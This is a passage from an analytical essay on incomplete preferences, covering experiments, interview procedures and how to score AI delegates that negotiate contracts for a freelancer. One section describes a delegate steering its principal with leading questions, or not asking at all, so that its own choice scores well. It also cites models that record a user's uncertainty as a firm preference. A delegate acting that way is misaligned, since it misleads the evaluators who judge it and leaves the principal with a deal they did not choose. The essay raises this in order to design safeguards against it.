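The share of people who cannot rank some options also depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier work includes experiments in which about 10% of people were undecided and one in which 87% were. In the experiments with about 10%, the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I don't know". In the one with 87%, people could mark any row of a price list as "not sure", but still had to name the price at which they would switch.

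Counting the people who have gaps in their preferences is a crude measure, because someone with one gap counts the same as someone with seventeen. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are overall, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes. They use these measures to define when one set of preferences is more incomplete than another.

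The amount also matters in the freelancer's case. After the two further answers narrowed w, the weight on pay, A and B were still unranked, but A was now unranked against B at 11 whole-number pay levels, down from 35.

### Why the figure of 95% is so high

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people compare the same gambles without the option of saying that two gambles were tied or that they couldn't rank them. In 14% of the cases where someone had ranked one gamble strictly above the other, they now chose the lower-ranked one. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as "indirectly revealed" incompleteness, and 95% of participants had at least one. Including the people who said "I don't know" brings the total to 98%.

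The figure is high partly because it counts anyone who reverses even once in dozens of comparisons. Someone with a complete ranking but a 7% chance of slipping at random on each of 45 comparisons has a 96% chance of reversing at least once. Slips may well have been that common. In a few pairs, one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, and participants failed to rank it higher 11% of the time.

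The pairs on which many people reversed were also the pairs on which others tended to say "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. This is the best evidence that reversals are more than slips, because it rules out slips that are equally likely on every pair. But people with complete preferences who sometimes slip would do so most often when two gambles were close in value, and other people might find those same pairs hard to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their data cannot separate incomplete preferences from *stochastic choice*, in which people with complete preferences choose with some randomness. The 95% is therefore best read as an upper bound. The 39% is closer to a lower bound, because it includes only people who noticed a gap and reported it.

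### Paying to decide later

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, looked for people who would pay to put off a choice. They recruited participants for two sessions a week apart and offered them a choice between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit to one immediately and receive a small bonus, or choose in the second session without it. For the freelancer, this would mean taking either A or B now with an extra point of pay, or choosing between the original A and B next week. Someone who is indifferent or already knows which option is better should take the bonus.

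Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Danan adds that their measure of indecisiveness was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

The method assumes that people are indecisive exactly when they would rather postpone the choice. This assumption fits people with unformed preferences, because they expect to find an answer. The experienced freelancer doesn't expect to find one and would take the bonus, so the method would miss the clearest gap. In Sen's terms, it detects tentative incompleteness but not assertive incompleteness.

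People who can rank the options may also postpone choosing between them. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people may postpone because their preferences change over time or because they like to keep their options open. The second session does not resolve this, because participants then had to choose, and a choice looks the same whether or not they have formed a ranking in the meantime.

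Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used headsets instead of lotteries in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They showed people 26 menus of two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end, for a fee of £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. Of the 154 people who were allowed to defer, 35% did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of their menus. The people who used "I don't know" in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment did so in only about 7% of comparisons. Headsets differ in more ways than simple gambles do, and most of the menus had more than two options, so some increase is unsurprising.

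A difference between the two headset experiments hints at the kind of gap. In the first, people could try the headsets before their final choice, while in the second they learned nothing new. If people had deferred mainly to get more information, they should have deferred less often in the second experiment. They deferred on an average of 4.8 menus, compared with 3.8 in the first, and the difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment's lower fee may have hidden a drop. Still, some people evidently paid to put off a choice even though they would learn nothing more about it. They may have wanted time to think or to avoid an unpleasant task.

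Costa-Gomes and colleagues caution that deferral alone does not identify incomplete preferences. In their first experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu contained a single headset and there was nothing to compare. The main analysis excludes these people. For 81% of the remaining people who deferred at least once, a model of incomplete preferences fit better than standard utility maximisation. In this model, a person chooses only if one option beats all the others and defers otherwise. The better fit is weak evidence for the model, because a standard utility maximiser never pays to defer. The model's perfect fit for 30% of them is stronger evidence.

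### Leaving the decision to chance

People who cannot decide sometimes toss a coin. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave participants 21 choices between two urns, with a €15 prize for drawing a ball of the right colour. One urn always held an unknown mix of colours. The other held 100 winning balls in the first choice and five fewer in each choice after that, down to none in the last. Participants could choose either urn or let a fair random device choose for them.

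A person with standard complete preferences should switch from the known urn to the unknown one at some point, and should be indifferent at one step at most, because five more winning balls would break any tie. This is the small-improvement argument turned into an experiment. Of the 35 people in the analysis, 48% left the choice to chance at two or more steps. (Cettolin and Riedl excluded another 20 people who had made plainly inferior choices at the first or last step, but report similar results with everyone included.)

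When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, 90% of people used the random device at most once. This suggests that people had used it because of the unknown urn, not out of carelessness. But anyone who wanted to win could have settled the choice by looking inside that urn. If these are gaps in people's preferences, they reflect missing information about the options, and the preferences are unformed.

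People may also randomise because they like to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, followed up the people who had repeatedly left the choice to chance. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about half of them would never pay a small amount to randomise, and about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the refusals to incomplete preferences and the payments to a taste for randomising. The rest behaved consistently with both explanations.

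Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, draw the opposite conclusion from people's willingness to pay. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. When an offer is low, the receiver's interest in money conflicts with a wish to be treated fairly. The 96 receivers could give a firm answer to each possible offer or set a probability of accepting it, and 86.5% set a probability between 0 and 1 for at least two offers. Ong and Qiu then drew one offer at random for each receiver. Of the 47 who had set a probability between 0 and 1 for the offer drawn, 66% were willing to pay to use that probability instead of a firm answer. Those who had chosen close to even odds would typically pay the most.

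Ong and Qiu treat willingness to pay to let chance decide as evidence of indecision, because someone who is merely indifferent would pay nothing. They assume that people who are torn judge each option by whichever of their conflicting utility functions rates it lowest. A freelancer who did this over the original range of weights would value B at 54.5 and A at 50. Signing A with a probability of 3/13, and B otherwise, gives an average utility of 56.9 at every weight, so this cautious freelancer would give up as much as 2.4 points to let chance decide with those odds. A freelancer who follows only the multi-utility rule has no such reason to give up points, because the rule does not rank the mixture against either contract.

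Whether payment reveals a gap in people's preferences or a taste for hedging depends on an assumption about how people act when they cannot rank options. The experiments do not test that assumption separately. Similarly, an interviewer whose principal says "toss a coin" cannot tell from this answer alone whether the principal is indifferent, likes to hedge or has no ranking.

The ultimatum game has the advantage that the receiver knows exactly what will follow from each answer, so missing facts cannot explain the hesitation. If a receiver has no ranking, the likely cause is a conflict between money and fairness. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing indeterminate preferences. Even so, people have little chance to work out what they think during an hour in a laboratory.

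Some people who randomise may be unsure what they prefer. Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024), in *Measuring decision confidence*, let people set the odds of receiving a lottery or a sure payment, and separately asked how confident they were in choosing between the two. The odds they set closely followed their stated confidence, with median correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. A freelancer who has a settled weight of 0.52 but does not know it might therefore hedge much like one who has no settled weight.

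### Looking for choices that no complete ranking allows

Halevy and colleagues work out what people with complete preferences could choose, under fairly weak assumptions, and look for choices outside those limits. This means they don't have to assume how people behave when they cannot rank options.

In one experiment, 218 participants saw pairs of shapes and could bet on which was larger, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, they stated the chance of winning that would make an ordinary lottery just as attractive, as either a single number or a range. They also had to choose between the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

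Someone who thinks that the left shape has a 60% chance of being larger should state 60% for the left bet and 40% for the right. Someone who dislikes uncertainty may state lower numbers for both and prefer a mixture of the bets to either one. Complete preferences can allow for this, and even for ranges, but only within limits. Let u(L) and u(R) be the upper ends of the ranges for the left and right bets. Halevy and colleagues prove that complete preferences require

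½ × [(u(L) + u(R))/2 + ½] ≥ the smaller of u(L) and u(R)

provided that the person likes a higher chance of winning, meets a weak form of transitivity and has *convex* preferences. Convexity means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, any mixture of them is too. Now take someone who gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. The left side of the inequality is 0.525 and the right side is 0.55, so no complete preferences of this kind could have produced the answer.

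Participants mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases, and complete preferences with a taste for hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% fell outside the limits. Halevy and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on incompleteness, because people who cannot rank the options may still choose in ways that a complete ranking allows. The bound depends on the other assumptions, since someone with a complete ranking who violated even the weak form of transitivity could also fall outside the limits.

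Halevy and colleagues also consider a model in which people randomise because they find it hard to commit firmly to one option. In this model, the difficulty depends only on the odds a person chooses, so it should be the same from one round to the next. But many participants gave single numbers in some rounds and wide ranges in others. This is evidence against that model, though not against every account in which people choose with some randomness.

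The experiment's comparison of squares with rectangles is especially relevant to contracts. Participants saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas, and were about equally good at picking the larger shape in each pair. They could compare the squares by judging one side, but had to combine two sides to compare the rectangles. Choices fell outside the limits in 19% of rounds with the squares and 28% with the rectangles. Half of the participants gave 50% for both bets with the squares, which indicates a tie, but only 18% did so with the rectangles. Having to combine two features seems to turn ties into gaps, even when the answer is no harder to get right.

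This is the most careful evidence of missing rankings in any of these experiments, but the rankings were missing only because participants lacked information. Everyone wanted the prize and one shape was larger, so measuring the shapes would have settled the choice. Halevy and colleagues chose the task to study uncertain beliefs without uncertain tastes. Their results support the view that people can lack a ranking when they lack information, but do not show that anyone would still lack one after learning everything relevant.

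### What forced choices do to a preference record

If a person cannot rank two options (a gap) and the interviewer insists on an answer, the record will contain a ranking that looks like any other. Sometimes the error can be detected because the person's answers conflict. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity when people had to choose. When they could report ties and gaps, the figure was 1.7% for strict rankings alone and 3.3% with ties included. Only 29% of the violations under forced choice involved a pair that the person had elsewhere marked as a tie or a gap, so most need another explanation.

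Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 57% of people who had to choose a headset from every menu were fully consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Part of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After a correction for this, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.57 and 0.61. Another experiment, which used money lotteries, found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups.

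The effect was much larger among people who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Only 47% of them were consistent when they had to choose, compared with 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive people, the figures were 70% and 72%. Forced choice seems to do little harm to people who know what they want. This fits Nielsen and Rigotti's view that forced choice works reasonably well in simple experiments where gaps are rare.

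Ties can cause conflicting answers too. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many items as they liked from 50 menus of gift cards. The choices of 100 of them came fairly close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie. But selecting two items out of three would also have suited someone who could not rank those two, because it kept both available for the final choice without penalty. Forcing people to select only one item removes even this ambiguous sign of a tie or an inability to rank.

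Among people who had to choose from every menu of headsets, the odds of an inconsistent choice also fell by about 5% with each new menu, while people who could defer showed no clear improvement. Forced choice may help people form preferences, or it may just teach them a rule they can apply without contradicting themselves. An evaluator cannot tell which has happened from the greater consistency alone.

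Suppose an interviewer presses the experienced freelancer for answers and gets the same two choices as in the Monday and Tuesday example, B over A+, then A over B. No weight fits both choices, so the scoring set is empty, and the evaluator can at least see that something has gone wrong.

A consistent rule for choosing between options one cannot rank is harder to detect. If the freelancer names the better-paid contract whenever the interviewer insists on an answer, they pick both A and C over B, which implies that w is at least 0.61. These answers are consistent with each other and with the freelancer's earlier ones. But A now scores at least 4.8 points higher than B at every remaining weight, so a delegate that signed B would fail under every utility function in the scoring set, even though the freelancer never preferred A to B.

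## How to question a principal so that the kinds of gap come apart

The interview proposed here lets the freelancer give answers other than contract A or contract B, and then changes one thing at a time. Each step draws on an experiment or a theory, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on real principals.

1. Ask which contract the freelancer would rather have, with "they are equally good" and "I cannot rank them" as separate answers.
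2. If the freelancer gives either of those answers, raise A's pay slightly and ask again.
3. Show what working under each contract would be like, and ask again.
4. Explain any term the freelancer does not understand, and ask again.
5. Offer to hold both contracts open for a week in return for a point of pay.
6. A week or more later, repeat the question in different words.

A freelancer who gives a firm answer at the start can skip to the last step.

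### Separating ties from gaps

A single "no preference" button would not be enough, because it would not distinguish conflict from indifference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges by several priorities at once, and they add up the evidence for each option separately. If pay has a weight of 0.54 and flexibility 0.46, A's extra 30 points of pay count for 16.2 and B's extra 35 points of flexibility count for 16.1. If one contract were instead just one point better on pay and the other one point better on flexibility, the figures would be 0.54 and 0.46. Both choices are almost evenly balanced, but only the choice between A and B involves a large sacrifice either way. Flanigan and Si call the first choice conflict and the second indifference.

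In their simulations, a learning algorithm needed considerably fewer questions when simulated people could report indecision, even if the report did not distinguish conflict from indifference. Real people may report indecision less reliably, but they do seem to experience it. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, each with three comparisons. In 18 of the interviews, the participant hedged, went back and forth or showed some other sign of indecision at least once. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," one participant said. Such signs show that a choice was hard, but a person who finds a choice hard may still have a ranking.

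Another way to distinguish ties from gaps is to let people select several options or pay a little to defer the choice. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) used this method, and its models fit nearly 60% of participants well. Most people had ties in their preferences, and any indecision was clearly distinct from those ties.

Raising A's pay by a point checks the freelancer's first answer, since the raise would break a tie. The interviewer should also ask whether the freelancer prefers the better-paid version to the original A, because someone who doesn't notice a one-point difference could give the same answers as someone with a gap.

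Larger changes show how wide a gap is. Suppose the freelancer says that B is better if A pays 73, and that A is better if it pays 85. These answers restrict w to between 0.5 and about 0.60, so the evaluator has learned something about the scoring set even if the freelancer still cannot rank the two at A's actual pay of 80.

### Examples and explanations

Some people cannot rank A and B because they don't know what a flexibility of 30 would mean for them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose a model of how such people form preferences, called CoPref (for "co-constructed preferences"). It keeps track of which features of a product a person has formed a preference about. A feature joins that set only after the right kind of help, and the model borrows three categories from information economics:

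- For a *search* feature, such as price, a question is enough.
- For an *experience* feature, the person has to see examples.
- For a *credence* feature, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, the person needs an explanation.

For the freelancer, pay is probably a search feature and flexibility an experience feature. Seeing a typical month's calendar would make the flexibility concrete. A clause about who owns unused drafts might be a credence feature.

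To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about the same ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could write down a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or answer "I don't care". Those who asked for help received it and then had a second chance to answer. They wrote down a preference in 85% of cases after examples and in 75% after explanations.

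Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for all 25 people. An interviewer therefore can't prepare one list of terms to explain to every principal.

Much of the remaining 15% and 25% may be indifference, so it would be a mistake to treat it as indeterminate preference. After receiving help, people could either write down a preference or choose "I don't care", and only a written preference counted as success. (Before any help, "I don't care" counted as a settled preference.) Some people may also have needed an explanation after seeing the examples, but the study gave only one kind of help per feature. It also didn't let people answer "I cannot rank these" or ask them to trade one feature against another, so it could not identify cases like that of the freelancer, who may know exactly how much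 pay and flexibility would be ideal and still be unable to rank A against B.

A written answer does not prove that the person has a stable preference either. Saracay and colleagues did not ask people again later, and they assume in their model that people never revise a preference once formed, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also had no comparison group that got a second chance to answer without help, so some people might have written an answer even without it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) warns that people may not express the same preference on another occasion, and that most preference surveys in AI do not account for this.

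Examples can also steer people. If the interviewer shows a quiet month under B and a frantic one under A, the principal may prefer B because of the months chosen. Showing a good month and a bad one under each contract would be fairer.

### Waiting and asking again

The offer of a week's delay is based on Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment. It should come after the examples and explanations, because otherwise the freelancer might accept only to find out what the contracts involve. People may also accept a delay because they like to keep their options open, so the interviewer should ask what the freelancer expects to be different in a week. An answer like "I'd like to call someone who has worked for this client" suggests an unformed preference. A freelancer who refuses the delay may have no ranking and not expect to form one, or may consider the contracts tied, though the small improvement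 should already have detected a tie.

The last step follows from Cailloux and Destercke's proposed definition of preference, under which a person prefers one option only if their attraction to it lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the choice is presented. They describe an experiment about a polluted beach, in which a full clean-up would cost $750,000 a year and a partial one $250,000. When people chose directly, 48% favoured the full clean-up. Others named the cost at which the two programmes would be equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied that the full clean-up was better.

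The interviewer can use the same pair of questions with the freelancer. Suppose the freelancer chooses B over A when asked directly, but a week later says that A would be as good as B if A paid 75. A actually pays 80, so the second answer implies that A is better. The disagreement is evidence that the freelancer has no settled ranking, so it would be wrong to average the two answers or keep only the later one.

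| Pattern of answers | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the contracts at once, gives a reason from experience, and repeats the ranking later | Unelicited preference | A simple rule, such as always taking the money |
| Calls them equal, and one more point of pay decides it | Indifference | A feeling that the change calls for a new answer |
| Cannot rank them at first, but can after examples or explanations, and repeats the ranking later | Unformed preference, now formed | Examples that favoured one contract |
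| Still cannot rank them, accepts the delay and names something to find out | Unformed preference | A liking for open options |
| Understands both contracts, refuses the delay and still cannot rank them later | Probably indeterminate preference | A ranking that more thought would reveal |
| Changes the answer when the wording changes | No settled ranking | Carelessness, or a real change in circumstances |

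### How an interview goes wrong

Repeating the same question is a weakness of this procedure. Someone who says "I cannot rank them" and is then asked four more times may conclude that this was the wrong answer. Interviewers can reduce the pressure by explaining at the start that they will repeat the question and that the answer doesn't have to change.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that even without pressure, the questions may create the preference, especially in unfamiliar situations. A ranking that appears halfway through the interview may be a real result of reflection, but the interviewer should record when it appeared.

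People also get tired, and *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) notes that they hesitate or cannot answer, and that questioning may take more time than they have. Four contracts make six pairs, so going through all six steps for every pair would take at least 36 questions. Here, B dominates D and C is never best, so only the ranking of A and B affects which contract the freelancer should sign, and the questions can be limited to that pair.

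Some questions ask for knowledge that people do not have. Few freelancers could say what w is, though many would supply a number if asked. Questions can also be too general. In Su, Liu and Hu's *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, mostly about their values and experiences. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. A language model that had read the whole interview predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly, compared with 39.2% for the same model with no information about them and 40.7% for guessing the most common answer among the other participants. For 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, an AI auditor found nothing in the interview that separated the person's answer from the alternatives. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones.

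The result supports asking about deals close to those on offer, although moral dilemmas differ from contracts and people may describe their working habits more usefully than their values. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the real decision, with questions about what people have done rather than about their ideals. They have not shown that this works, and their own fixed questions partly followed this advice without improving the predictions.

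Even questions about real contracts can miss a preference about how several deals fit together. A freelancer who wants one well-paid contract and one flexible one each year can't rank A and B without knowing what else they will sign. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons between single contracts cannot reveal some such preferences, however many answers the interviewer collects. The interviewer would have to ask about combinations of contracts.

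### Who should ask the questions

A delegate should not control the interview that an evaluator will use to judge it. Suppose it has almost closed the deal on A and asks, "You'd want the higher rate, wouldn't you?" If the freelancer agrees, the record will contain a ranking that makes A the best contract. A delegate could also gain by not asking, because both A and B are potentially optimal while the gap remains.

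This can happen even when the delegate isn't trying to cheat. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on questions that a person's stated preferences left open. When comparing two bundles of items, models sometimes chose the one with the person's highest-ranked item without saying they had assumed this rule. On another set of open questions, GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time when it had that option, and Gemini never did. Without the option, almost all the uncertain answers became "yes". A delegate with the same habit could record the freelancer's "I'm not sure" as a preference when summarising the interview.

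The evaluator, or a separate interviewer with no stake in the deal, should therefore conduct the main interview, preferably before the delegate starts negotiating. An AI interviewer built on the same language model as the delegate would lack the delegate's incentive but might share its habits, so the evaluator should keep the freelancer's exact words as well as any summary.

The delegate should still be able to ask the principal questions, because a client may propose a term that nobody foresaw and the delegate would otherwise have to guess the principal's preference. The questions should have a fixed form, with "equal" and "cannot rank" among the possible answers. The delegate should pass the full exchange to the evaluator, who can repeat some of the questions later.

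### Statements and choices

An interviewer can ask the freelancer to describe what matters or infer it from the freelancer's choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 people, who made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and later made 13 similar choices. An AI that had seen only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and one that had seen only the instructions predicted 71%. Without any information about the person, 65% were predicted correctly.

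Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions people wrote, as long as the choices were not too easy. Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices reached 73%, almost as high as the choices themselves, so the problem was mostly with what people wrote. The results probably differ from those of Su and colleagues' interviews partly because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones.

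Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among people for whom one was better, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than chance. An interviewer should therefore collect both choices and instructions instead of letting the principal pick one.

The predictions based on choices and those based on instructions disagreed about a quarter of the time. When Ellis and Huang gave an AI both kinds of evidence, Claude's answers matched the instruction-based predictions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4's in 49%, so the same evidence can lead to different rankings depending on the model. An evaluator looking for gaps can use the disagreements to decide where to ask more questions.

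Participants in this experiment had no way to answer that they couldn't rank two lotteries, so a correct prediction does not show that the person had a preference. Choices also don't show why a ranking is missing. To learn why, the interviewer needs statements such as "I can't tell until I know the hours".

### Close, or merely hard to assess

It might seem easier to skip the interview and study the contracts that the freelancer has chosen before. These are *passive* comparison data, which means that nobody varied the information or the options to see what would change. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows why such data cannot identify the cause of an even split. In Xing's model, the chance of choosing A over B depends on three quantities:

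log odds of choosing A = η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better A is than B on full reflection, β is how much of that difference the person notices, and η stands for habits such as picking the first option. Suppose η is zero. If Δ is 0.2 and β is 1, the options are close and the person sees the difference clearly. If Δ is 2 and β is 0.1, A is much better but the person barely notices. In both cases the person chooses A about 55% of the time.

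More data of the same kind would not help. Xing proves that if habits can differ from one pair to the next, any set of values for the options can fit the observed choices. Even if the evaluator knew β, knew that habits played no part, and needed to find out only which contract was better, it would still take a lot of data. If |βΔ| is 0.2, Xing's bound implies that keeping the risk of error to 5% takes at least 82 independent choices, which is more contracts of the same kind than any freelancer signs.

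Uneven attention can also distort a utility function an evaluator fits to the choices. Xing gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose the better option more often in every pair, but they notice the difference between the lower two far more readily than the other differences. The standard fitting method then ranks the middle option first.

Xing's model assumes that the true difference, Δ, always has a value. If some preferences are indeterminate, an even split has a third possible explanation, which is that Δ has no value.

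An interview can do better because the interviewer can change the conditions. If the freelancer moves from "I cannot rank them" to a clear choice after seeing a calendar, the difference was probably hard to assess. If the freelancer remains undecided, slightly improving one contract can show whether the two were tied. Response times may also help, as Xing suggests. But people may be slow because they have no ranking, because the choice is close or because the description is confusing. A long pause doesn't show which of these is the cause, so it is a reason to ask another question.

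### When to stop and what to record

The interviewer can stop once no further answer would change which deal to sign, or when another question would take more effort than its answer is likely to be worth. The interview should also end if the freelancer is tired or the deadline has arrived, even if the cause of the gap is still unclear. "Probably indeterminate" is the strongest label an interview can justify, because more thought might always have produced an answer. Even that label requires that the freelancer understood both contracts, had time to think, and still could not rank them when asked again in different words.

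When questions remain open at the end, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* suggests using software to find a model that fits the answers. That is reasonable for someone who needs a working model, but as a scoring standard, the result would be as arbitrary as a single value of w.

The record should keep the answers separate from the interviewer's interpretation. An entry for the experienced freelancer might read:

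> The principal could not rank A against B on 3 June, or on 12 June when the question was worded differently. They had seen calendars for both and had no questions about the terms. They said B is better if A pays 73, and A is better if it pays 85. They refused a week's delay that would have lost them one point. Their preference between A and B is probably indeterminate.

For the freelancer who has only worked fixed hours and had to sign on Friday, the entry might end with "The preference is unformed. A trial month would probably settle it, but there was no time for one." Another evaluator could disagree with either label and still use the answers.

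The record should also include who asked each question, the exact wording, and the answer options. If the freelancer picks B only because the deadline has arrived, the record should show a decision to sign B but no ranking of A and B.

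## Which gaps should widen the scoring set

Once the record labels the gap between contracts A and B as unelicited, unformed or indeterminate, the evaluator has to decide how that label affects the delegate's score. One simple rule is that only indeterminate preferences should widen the scoring set. If the freelancer has a ranking of A and B, or would form one after seeing a calendar, the evaluator scores the delegate by that ranking. If neither is true, the evaluator keeps every weight that fits the freelancer's answers in the set.

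The rule concerns the *outcome score*, which measures the quality of the deal the delegate reached. A separate *conduct score* measures how well the delegate acted on what it knew or could have found out.

### Losses the principal would recognise

The freelancer who quit the agency over late hours would choose B without hesitating. Suppose their weight on pay, w, is 0.45, and the delegate signs A without asking. B is worth 58.25 points to them and A only 52.5, so the delegate's choice leaves them 5.75 points worse off, and they would notice on reading the contract. An evaluator who keeps every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 would find A potentially optimal and would not penalize the delegate.

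A wide set also rewards the delegate for not asking, because an answer of "B" would leave only one contract it could sign without losing marks. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) considers it an advantage of several decision rules that fewer options remain optimal as beliefs become more definite. This helps people making their own decisions, but it gives a delegate less room for error after every question it asks.

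Evaluators can also make the set too narrow. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) describes a method that keeps only the utility functions that put some minimum distance between options a person has ranked. Raising the minimum can leave fewer undominated options. If the evaluator assumed that each of the freelancer's first two answers reflected a difference of at least 5 points, the range of weights would shrink to 0.5–0.6, as it did earlier after two further answers, but without any new information from the freelancer.

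### Losses the delegate could not avoid

Now suppose the freelancer is on a long flight when both offers are about to expire. The delegate has only the two recorded comparisons to go on. It signs A and learns the next day that w is 0.45. It seems unfair to mark the delegate down for signing A when it had no way of learning w in time.

This is a good objection to blaming the delegate, but the freelancer still has the wrong contract. With two scores, the evaluator can record both facts. Here are four delegates for the same freelancer:

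| What the delegate did | Contract signed | Points lost | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked and followed the answer | B | 0 | Good |
| Could have asked but guessed | B | 0 | Questionable |
| Could have asked but guessed | A | 5.75 | Questionable |
| Could not ask and made a reasonable guess | A | 5.75 | Good |

A single score would hide these differences. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to protect their users' interests, one prompt tells a judge model to consider both whether the agent made progress and whether it protected the user's negotiating position. The judge returns only one of four permitted numbers, so an agent that learned everything it needed but gave away its user's position could get the same score as an agent that protected the position but learned nothing.

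*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, reports the value of the deal separately from three other measures: whether the agent agreed only when a worthwhile deal was possible, how well it understood its opponent, and whether it kept to the rules. This makes it easier to see where a loss came from. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks an agent's duties separately from the deal and concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove the agent represented its principal faithfully.

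If the evaluator never learns the freelancer's ranking either, it has to keep the full range of weights even for an unelicited preference, but the range then describes what the evaluator does not know. Signing A lost the freelancer some definite number of points between 0 and 9. Jansen and colleagues distinguish a strong view of a set of acceptable options, which treats the options as optimal, from a weak view, which holds that the available information gives no grounds to reject them. Only the weak view is justified for an unelicited preference, so the evaluator should report "loss unknown, at most 9 points", not "no loss".

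### What a question is worth

Whether the delegate should have asked depends partly on how much the answer would have helped. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard formula from decision theory to AI agents. An agent has a belief b about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action given that belief. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = average of V after hearing the answer to q − V(b)

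The agent asks if this value is greater than the cost of the question to the user.

Suppose the delegate considers every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 equally likely. Without asking, it would sign A, which has an average utility of 57.5, compared with 56.75 for B. If it asks which contract the freelancer prefers, there is a 6/13 chance that the answer is B, in which case B's utility averages 57.96. Otherwise the answer is A, whose utility then averages 60.96. The overall average is 59.58, so asking raises average utility by about 2.08 points. Learning the exact value of w would not raise it further, because no other contract is ever best.

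If the freelancer's earlier answers have narrowed the range to 0.5–0.6, the same question is worth only 0.48 points. The chance that A is the wrong contract has fallen much less, from 46% to 38%, but the two contracts are now so close that choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

A rule based only on the chance of a mistake doesn't account for this. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that must tell a real change in a user's preferences from tampering with the agent's memory, derives such a rule, under which the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The rule is correct when all mistakes are equally bad, but it would treat the wide and narrow ranges almost alike.

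The size of the penalty for a question relative to a mistake also matters. In the basic model of *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a question carries the same penalty as one wrong guess about the user's preferences. With equal penalties, a question about A and B would never be worth asking, since it prevents less than half a mistake on average. The paper also tests other ratios.

Dong and colleagues' method takes the size of a mistake into account. They had language models estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's answers, then tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task.

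The formula assumes that the user has a preference to discover. If the freelancer's preference is indeterminate, the formula still gives the question a value of 0.48 or 2.08 points, even though the freelancer has no answer to give. A delegate should therefore multiply that value by the chance that the freelancer can answer.

The same adjustment applies to waiting. Giving up a point of pay to hold both contracts open for a week lowers the freelancer's utility by 0.55 points on average. Over the wide range, waiting is worthwhile if the freelancer has more than about a 26% chance of forming a ranking during the week. Over the narrow range, it isn't worthwhile even if they are certain to form one. This weakens one of the interviewer's tests, because a freelancer with an unformed preference should also refuse the delay when so little is at stake.

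### Which moment's preference counts

Unformed preferences are harder to score because the ranking does not yet exist when the delegate signs. For the freelancer who has only worked fixed hours, the evaluator could use the ranking the freelancer would have formed with some help before signing, or the one the freelancer holds after six months in the job.

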